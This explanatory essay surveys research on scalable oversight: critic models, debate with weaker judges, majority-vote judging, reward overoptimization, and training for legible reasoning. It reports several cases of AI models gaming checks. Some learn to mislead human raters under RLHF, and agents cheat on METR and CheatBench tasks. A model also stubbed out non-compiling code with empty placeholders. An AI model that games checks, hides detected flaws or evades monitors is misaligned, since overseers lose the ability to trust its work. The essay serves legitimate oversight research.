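*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI study by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), distinguishes three abilities. In its main task, a model summarises one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. *Generating* means writing the summary, *discriminating* means telling whether a summary has a flaw, and *critiquing* means putting the flaw into words. In one example, a summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom. A model that only discriminates would label the summary flawed, while a critique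 adds that the kingdom is in a video game, which a reader can confirm from the passage.

The researchers compared the abilities by the quality of the summary each one led to. For generating, they took the average quality of a single summary. For discriminating, the model wrote two summaries and picked the one it scored as less likely to be flawed. For critiquing, the model critiqued each summary, and a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The researchers then picked the summary with the less serious flaw.

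If 60% of a model's summaries are flawless, both summaries in a pair are flawed 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so a perfect selector would pick a flawless summary 84% of the time. If selecting by the model's own scores yields a flawless summary 75% of the time and selecting by its critiques does so 68% of the time, discriminating beats critiquing by 7 percentage points. A gap like this suggests that the model detects some flaws without stating them.

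Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and for 3-SAT problems. On two other tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering reading questions, critiquing did better. This is possible because a person checks the critiques, so suggesting flaws that may not be real can improve the model's results. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same size from the weakest model to the strongest, with no sign that more capable models would close it.

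If a model detects a flaw but doesn't state it, its overseer can't confirm the verdict. The overseer can reject everything the model marks as flawed, but will then lose some good texts without knowing which. The model may also be relying on something other than a flaw in the text. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a summary's author by style and give a low score because that author often makes mistakes. Such verdicts could be right more often than chance even though the model hasn't identified a particular flaw.

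### What critics add to human checking

The same study tested whether critiques help people. Paid reviewers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. Some summaries came from writers who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the model's help. Those writers considered 73% of the unaided reviewers' criticisms valid and 71% of the aided reviewers', so the model's help did not add many false alarms.

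The aided reviewers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, on a task that takes a person ten minutes at most. The results also don't show how much critiques would help with text that a reviewer could not assess alone. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own work improved faster. Saunders and colleagues did not claim that this trend would continue.

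Two years later OpenAI trained critic models to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that the models caught more bugs than the human contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had wrongly accepted as "flawless".

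The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to change working code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A person can often test a reported bug by running the program, so checking code is a favourable case for human review.

### Weaker judges in 2024

Debate experiments need questions that the judge can't easily answer but the researchers can. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (word fragments). The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and any passages they quoted. A program marked which quotations were genuine.

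They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges had to choose between two answers, with these results:

| What the judge had | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

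Khan and colleagues found that making the consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate, but making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. This supports the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can trust the quotations.

But the debaters might have helped mainly by passing on what was in the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this by including tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters did. Its nine tasks included mathematics, logic and questions about images, and its judges were models, mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it did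 not beat giving the judge the text. On the other tasks, debate was at most slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the model convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When the model faced an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Training the stronger model on the judge's verdicts from consultancy would therefore risk reinforcing the model's mistakes.

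### Whether the judge checks the critic

Experiments with newer models help explain why debate works in some cases and not in others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer, a critic agree or disagree with it, and then a weaker model judge it. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

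In a test of five pairs of models, the stronger model in each pair served as both proposer and critic. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that the judges passed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as without the critic. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

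In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, solving 60–74% of the problems but judging 76–91% of the answers correctly. Debate worked in only three of the pairs, so this advantage was not enough to make it work. In those three, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

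Elasky and colleagues examined transcripts to see how often the judge worked through the answer itself before reaching a correct verdict. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The critic in that pair was also no better than the judge at classifying answers, so we can't tell from the experiment which problem mattered more. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could check for both problems before relying on a critic.

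Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost none of the verdicts. In theory, debaters need many rounds to narrow a long dispute to one point, but one failing input can be enough to show that a short program is wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether longer debates would help with a 300-page drug study.

### Human judges and model judges

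*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human and AI judges on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, including mirror life, which is organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic.

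Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

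The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant drop, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. These results are hard to compare fairly with those for people because most of the models had far more prior knowledge of the topics. A judge that starts at 85% has little to gain from a debate and can lose a lot, since one debater always argues for the wrong answer. When the researchers instructed model judges to start with true or false beliefs, some models improved and others did not.

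An overseer has to decide whether to show a judge the debate at all, because the judge may be more accurate without it. The overseer can test this on questions with known answers, but can't be sure the result will hold for questions whose answers nobody knows.

### When a model of similar size can check

A checker doesn't always have to be more capable than the generator. It may be enough for the checker to make different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read each answer and measured how improbable the answer was according to that model. Their measure is

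perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability that the second model gives to token t. For an answer of one token, this is simply 1/p. Suppose a model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. If the checker gives "1942" a probability of 1%, the perplexity is 100. If it gives the right answer, "1941", a probability of 80%, the perplexity of that answer is 1.25. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

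How much a stronger checker helped depended on the task:

- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, a bigger difference in ability did not make the check more accurate. Models of the same size from different families did as well as much larger ones.
- On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, stronger checkers did better. The chance that a wrong answer got a higher perplexity than a right one was 78% when the checker was much more accurate than the generator, and 59% when their accuracy was similar.
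- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, there was no clear trend, and the signal was weak.

For the mathematics problems, it worked much better to have the second model solve the problem and check whether the two answers matched. But this takes more computation, and the second model has to be able to solve the problem itself.

On TriviaQA, Qwen 7B's signal was worse than guessing when it checked answers from Mistral 7B, a model of nearly equal accuracy. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge. They tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters and never used a checker less accurate than the generator. The MMLU result therefore supports using a different model of similar size as a checker, but leaves open whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

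### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

A model may recognise a correct fact even if it can't produce it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this the factual generation-verification gap. A model's ability to recognise a fact depends on what it saw in training, whereas a finished exam timetable is easy to check because of the structure of the problem.

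Researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm the cure before they could name it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to name it collapsed, while their ability to confirm it declined more slowly.

The researchers also replaced some of the facts with new ones. After training on text that named a different cure, the models gave the new answer when asked an open question. But when asked about each cure separately, they often confirmed both. A judge model could therefore pass an out-of-date answer that it would not have given itself. One precaution is to ask the judge for its own answer before showing it the answer to be checked.

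Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 by comparing facts that get different amounts of coverage online: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. With too little coverage, the models could neither produce nor recognise the right answer. With more, they could recognise it but not reliably produce it, and with plenty of coverage they could do both. The lottery numbers never reached that last stage. Asking a model to check a fact therefore helps most when the fact is moderately well covered and least when it is obscure, though obscure facts are often the ones a user most needs to check.

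### Stronger generators and fixed checks

As generators improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on a set of programming problems and used a larger set of tests to find wrong programs that the original tests had missed. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early and fairly weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

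A stronger model can still be the better choice. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 1,000 programs, and 800 of the weak model's programs are wrong but only 100 of the strong model's are. If every correct program passes, then at the rates above, 12 of the weak model's wrong programs also pass and make up 5.7% of its accepted programs. For the strong model, 31 wrong programs pass, but they make up only 3.3% of its accepted programs. With the strong model, the user gets far more working programs and a smaller share of wrong ones, but also more wrong programs in total.

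Iyengar found a similar effect with reward models, which give an answer a numerical score. For 16 of 19 reward models, a larger model's wrong answers to mathematics problems passed a fixed threshold more often than a smaller model's did. The effect disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. It had arisen because the larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong. But resetting the threshold requires a sample of answers already known to be right, which may not exist for the work that most needs checking.

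### Five judges with the same blind spot

If one judge passes too many wrong answers, adding more judges seems an obvious remedy. Suppose each of five judges passes a given wrong answer 20% of the time, and their verdicts are independent. The chance that at least three of them pass it is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. If all five have the same blind spot and always give the same verdict, the rate stays at 20%.

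Real judges usually share some of their errors but not all. Suppose one wrong answer in ten gets past every judge, and each judge independently passes one in nine of the rest. Each judge then passes 20% of wrong answers overall, but a majority of five passes about 11%. Adding more judges can't bring the rate below 10%, because one wrong answer in ten gets past them all.

A majority vote can be worse than a single judge. If each judge has a 60% chance of passing a wrong answer, a majority of five independent judges will pass it about 68% of the time. Voting favors the verdict that each judge is more likely to give, so it helps only if that verdict tends to be right.

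Iyengar studied how eight judge models handled 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For a third of these answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer as correct. Using the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%.

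Write F₁ and T₁ for the shares of wrong and right answers that one verdict accepts, and F₉ and T₉ for the shares that a majority of nine accepts. For a given mix of right and wrong answers, the extra verdicts make the accepted pile worse if

F₉ / F₁ > T₉ / T₁

On MATH-500, the left side of the inequality was 1.052 and the right side 1.026, so the set of accepted answers got slightly worse, but the share of problems the system answered correctly hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority of nine accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, this raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. All the answers came from an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the figures may differ for newer ones. A developer could use the inequality to decide whether extra judges are worth paying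 for, but only with a sample of answers that someone has already marked.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges do better when they discuss a case. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with minority judges giving up right answers 18.7% of the time and correcting wrong ones 25.8% of the time. Requiring agreement made matters worse for the single-model panels. The researchers had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, which may partly explain why those judges resisted changing their answers.

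Discussion did not help the human judges either. They did best when they read the debate and then voted separately, with confident judges' votes counting for more. This raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. People discussing a case can share useful facts, but they can also persuade one another of the same mistake. For model panels, using different models mattered more than adding judges. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

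### Persuasive models and human judges

A human judge also has to resist arguments that are convincing but wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and practised for hours. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising donations to Save the Children.

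The AI's advantage seemed to come from giving people more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts did as well as an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A judge who receives many claims quickly may not have time to check most of them, and may be impressed by how many there are.

The study is a good reason not to treat a person's agreement as proof that a model is right. But it measured how well AI could persuade people, not how often they ended up believing something false, and persuasion can also correct mistakes. Whether to give more to a charity is also partly a question of values, so the donations don't show that anyone misjudged a factual claim.

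In a debate, an equally capable model argues for the other side. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, greater persuasive skill made judges less accurate when one model argued alone and more accurate when two models argued against each other. The judges could rely on verified quotations, and the whole exchange was limited to 900 words. A word limit gives the judge less to check, but it also leaves an honest debater less room to explain a subtle error.

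## What happens when outputs are selected to pass a check

Most of these experiments tested judges and critics on answers that had not been selected to pass their checks. In practice, developers often generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the model to write answers that score well. This *selection pressure* can make a check much less reliable even though the checker hasn't changed.

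Suppose a checker passes 10% of wrong answers, and a model faces a problem it can't solve. If the model submits one answer, that answer has a 10% chance of passing. Repeated attempts amount to a search for the checker's mistakes, so if the model can submit up to 20 answers and stop when one passes, the chance that a wrong answer gets through rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, provided the checker's mistakes are independent.

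### Keeping the best of many outputs

Suppose a company has a model write 100 versions of a sales letter and sends the one that a judge model scores highest. How good the winning letter is depends on how closely the scores follow quality. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) work this out for a simple case in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*.

Measure each letter's quality Q and score S in standard deviations above or below the average, and assume that the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve) with correlation r. Then

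Q = rS + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is the part of the quality that is unrelated to the score. Z is zero on average. The company picks the winner by its score alone, so the winner's Z is also zero on average, and

expected quality of the winner = r × expected highest of N scores

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge would therefore gain the company about 2.5 standard deviations of quality, but a judge with r = 0.5 gains it only about 1.25. For that weaker judge, the figures are:

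| Letters to choose from | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

The winning letter's score overstates its quality, and the overstatement grows with the number of letters. A judge this poor also needs almost 600 letters to match what a perfect judge gets from 10.

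But more selection never makes the letter worse in this model. A weak judge wastes effort, but the company is still better off using it than picking a letter at random.

### Why quality can fall as the score rises

Real checkers can do worse than this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected answers that a smaller model scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and tracked how the large model scored them, treating its score as their true quality.

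At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score began to fall while the smaller model's kept rising. When the researchers kept the best of n answers, the true quality closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model ordinarily writes, and α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at 1 when picking the top-scoring of about 150 answers and drops to about 0.8 when picking the top-scoring of 10,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Quality rose and fell in a similar way under reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher scores, but the formula was slightly different.

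More training data for the reward model raised true quality and reduced the gap between the scores. A larger generator did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did. This is mildly encouraging for weak checkers, but the comparison involved only two sizes of an old model.

Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality always rises with the score, as it does for the sales letters. More likely, the checker relies on features that accompany quality only in ordinary outputs. Suppose people usually prefer a 300-word answer to a 50-word one, and a reward model learns to favour length. This works well until selection picks a 5,000-word answer full of padding. Gao and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it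 becomes a target.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 when they trained models directly on preferences.

Quality doesn't always fall, though. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, a weak checker chose among short programs by looking at their instructions without running them. The quality of its choices peaked when it picked from about 512 programs, then declined. When the set of possible programs was larger, quality levelled off instead, and a stronger checker's choices were still improving when it picked from 4,096. The researchers had predicted that the weak checker would also fail in the larger set, but they report that they were wrong.

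### Judge models under pressure

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested judge models on ordinary programming problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and a judge chose among them by reading the code. The researchers then ran tests to compare each choice with the best program available.

When Haiku was also the judge, the programs it chose were 83.5% as good as the best available when it had two to choose from and 72.9% as good when it had 32. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, the figure fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, which could be due to chance. These percentages can fall even while the chosen programs get better, because the best of 32 programs is usually better than the best of two. But the weaker judge missed more of the available improvement when it had more programs to choose from.

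The weaker judge made serious mistakes even when no one was trying to fool it. On 13% of the problems used for this comparison, it gave an ordinary attempt at least 0.8 out of 1, while the tests gave the same attempt no more than 0.2. The researchers also asked a model to write subtly wrong code, but most of that code was correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate deception.

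Training can put more pressure on a checker than choosing from 32 programs does. In another experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model to score well with a fixed reward model. Its scores rose, but its results on real tests fell by 90%. When they kept updating the reward model with a limited supply of real test results, the trained model did six times as well on the tests as it had with the fixed one. Updating the reward model with a judge model's verdicts, on the same budget, did not work as well.

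The source of the corrections matters, since a second judge may share the first one's mistakes, while a failed test gives the reward model information that neither judge had. Showing a judge a list of its own past errors made its scores less accurate.

Reddy M and Karmakar want to extend this approach beyond code. They propose *proof-carrying cognition*, in which a model would express its reasoning as claims with probabilities attached. A second model would predict whether each claim will turn out to be true. These predictions would provide an immediate reward for the first model, and real outcomes would later be used to correct them. Reddy M and Karmakar have tested only small parts of this scheme. It also requires claims that real outcomes can show to be true or false, so it would not help with moral recommendations.

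### The verifier's law

The same considerations suggest which skills AI training will improve fastest. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to verify and therefore, by his law, easy to train AI to do:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A checker can assess a solution within seconds.
- It can assess many solutions at the same time.
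- Its verdicts are closely correlated with quality.
- It can rank solutions by how good they are.

The fourth property corresponds to a high r in the sales-letter example. The other properties let developers run the check often enough for the model to learn from it.

Wei's example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, has been applied to such problems. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, for example.

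His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But he points out that a benchmark rarely becomes popular unless it is easy to check. The evidence is therefore one-sided, because there are few measurements of progress on tasks that are hard to check. The law is still plausible, since training requires some signal, but it is only a rule of thumb.

Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on verifiable tasks than on others. Selecting outputs that pass a weak check adds a further problem. If a developer trains a model to review leases using ratings from people who spend five minutes on each review, training will reward clear writing, a confident tone and citations that look right, but it will reward sound legal judgment only as far as the raters can recognise it in five minutes. The model may therefore become more convincing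 much faster than it becomes more accurate, and a client who has seen it do well on checkable work may trust its lease reviews too much.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with a reward model that imitates their judgments. The study used two small models from 2023. One chose between two answers to each question about a long story and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

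For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments on this task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers to the story questions and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The evaluators' mistakes became more common:

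| Task | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the wrong programs had become harder to read and more likely to pass those tests. In the story task, the model's made-up evidence had become more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers more consistent. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness itself, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

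Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with the story experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report that the training code cut off the stories so early that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was given none of the story. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the model could learn little except how to make its answers sound right.

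The three researchers repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy barely improved. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other reward model's training. They found that the experiment's code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they didn't rerun that training.

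The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading. It is better evidence about what happens when a checker can't see the relevant facts, since in that setting the model learned to persuade without becoming more accurate. According to Fluri and colleagues, Wen defended the missing stories by pointing out that the judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments hadn't read the full stories either. But those judges could rely on verified quotations and, in debates, on an opponent's objections, while someone who asks for advice on a subject they know nothing about may have neither.

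### When cheating changes the measurement

Selection pressure also affects attempts to measure what a model can do. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbade.

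| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

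These estimates also depend on METR's ability to spot cheating. METR was somewhat reassured because the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Training against detected cheating can reduce cheating, but it can also favour the kinds that nobody detects, and an outside observer would see the same result either way.

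Other tests suggest that cheating depends heavily on the situation. *CheatBench* (2026) compares nine AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Some agents that rarely cheated on one kind of task cheated often on another, so a clean record on programming tasks, for example, is limited evidence that an agent won't cheat on research tasks. Telling the agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating.

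A false acceptance can also encourage more cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), some agents saw that a check had accepted an earlier cheat. When they moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new conversation may therefore prevent much of the spread, but many agents cheated without an example to follow.

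### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also use selection pressure to make text easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call reasoning *legible* if it is clear and easy to check. They trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that it would accept. The verifier then trained on the incorrect solutions it had accepted, so the next helpful prover faced a better verifier.

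During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although training used only the small verifier. This is promising for oversight because it suggests that a weak model can stand in for a human reader during training.

But people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because training against a small verifier had made its wrong solutions more convincing to people too. So readers can't take a clear, well-organised solution as a sign of honest work unless they know what the training rewarded.

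A model trained to write correct solutions that a small verifier can follow is less accurate than one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026) call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax" in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. One possible reason is that a correct solution earns less reward if the verifier can't follow it, so the model may give up methods that work but are hard to explain.

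Kim and Lee propose splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form that is easy to check, and has to keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. Suppose the solver's answer to 17 × 24 is 418. A faithful translator might write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 418. A reader can quickly see that the sum should be 408.

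The method works only if the translator is faithful. A translator that wrote 17 × 4 = 78 would make the final addition correct and move the mistake to a step the solver may never have taken. Kim and Lee design the training game so that faithful, checkable translation is the best strategy once neither side can improve, but a real model may stop learning before it gets there. The training also needs problems with known answers. A developer who used it to make mathematical solutions easier to follow would have to test separately whether the same model's review of a merger had become easier to check or only more convincing.

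## Checking by tests and by outcomes

A checker is less likely to be misled by a convincing explanation if she ignores it and looks at what happens when someone uses the text. For example, if a model gives a baker a new bread recipe, the baker doesn't have to understand why it calls for less yeast. She can bake a batch, sell it next to her usual loaf, and see which one customers buy again.

A baker can check a new bread recipe by its sales because she can count the loaves she sells and has her answer within a week. Without her usual loaf as a comparison, she couldn't tell whether the new bread sold well because of the recipe or because the week was busy. If the new bread is inedible, she loses only some flour. In general, checking by outcomes requires a result that someone can measure, a short enough wait, a comparison, and a failure that the user can recover from. Software often meets all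 four conditions. A forecast for 2040 involves a long wait, national policy rarely allows a good comparison, and some plans could do permanent harm the first time anyone carried them out.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the job took 11 days, with one engineer in charge and up to about 64 copies of the model working at once. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model.

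If an engineer can review 200 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines takes about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. The new code was even longer, and the final change added just over a million lines. Sumner read a lot of it himself, side by side with the original. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They were told to look for mistakes and did not see the author's reasoning. Rust's compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash, except in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the new code.

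But Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, a third language, so he could run them unchanged on the new program. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. He merged the new code after every test had passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted, and he made sure the tests were really running. He had reason to check, because when he first asked the model to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders.

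A translated program is unusually easy to test, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Someone who asks a model for a new feature, by contrast, has to decide what the feature should do in every situation and then write tests for it.

### Mistakes that the tests did not reveal

Sumner lists 19 known *regressions*, things that worked before a change and stopped working after it. The team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

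In one case, a line of the old program both performed a step and checked that it gave the expected result. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program. Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the release version that users get, so that version skipped the step. As a result, some web pages stopped updating properly while developers were editing them. A reader comparing the two lines could easily have approved the translation.

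In another case, the new program crashed on text in a two-byte encoding if the text had an odd number of bytes. The old program had ignored the extra byte. The model had also left a temporary number in the code that handles file names, which reduced the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, fewer than some real projects have.

More than a million checks failed to reveal these mistakes because programmers write tests for the situations they think of. If the tests were a random sample of what users do, passing them would put an upper bound on the failure rate, just as random checks of a model's judgments put a bound on the share that are false. About 3,000 random uses without a failure would be good evidence that the program fails less than once in a thousand uses, and equally good evidence for a rate below one in a million would take about three million. Bun's 1.4 million checks do not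 provide such a bound, because nobody drew them at random from real use.

Developers can look for unexpected situations by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. After the translation, Bun's team did 100 billion of these runs on the parts that read code and data files, which led to about 15 fixes. A fuzzer easily detects a crash, but it can detect a wrong output that looks ordinary only if it has a correct one for comparison.

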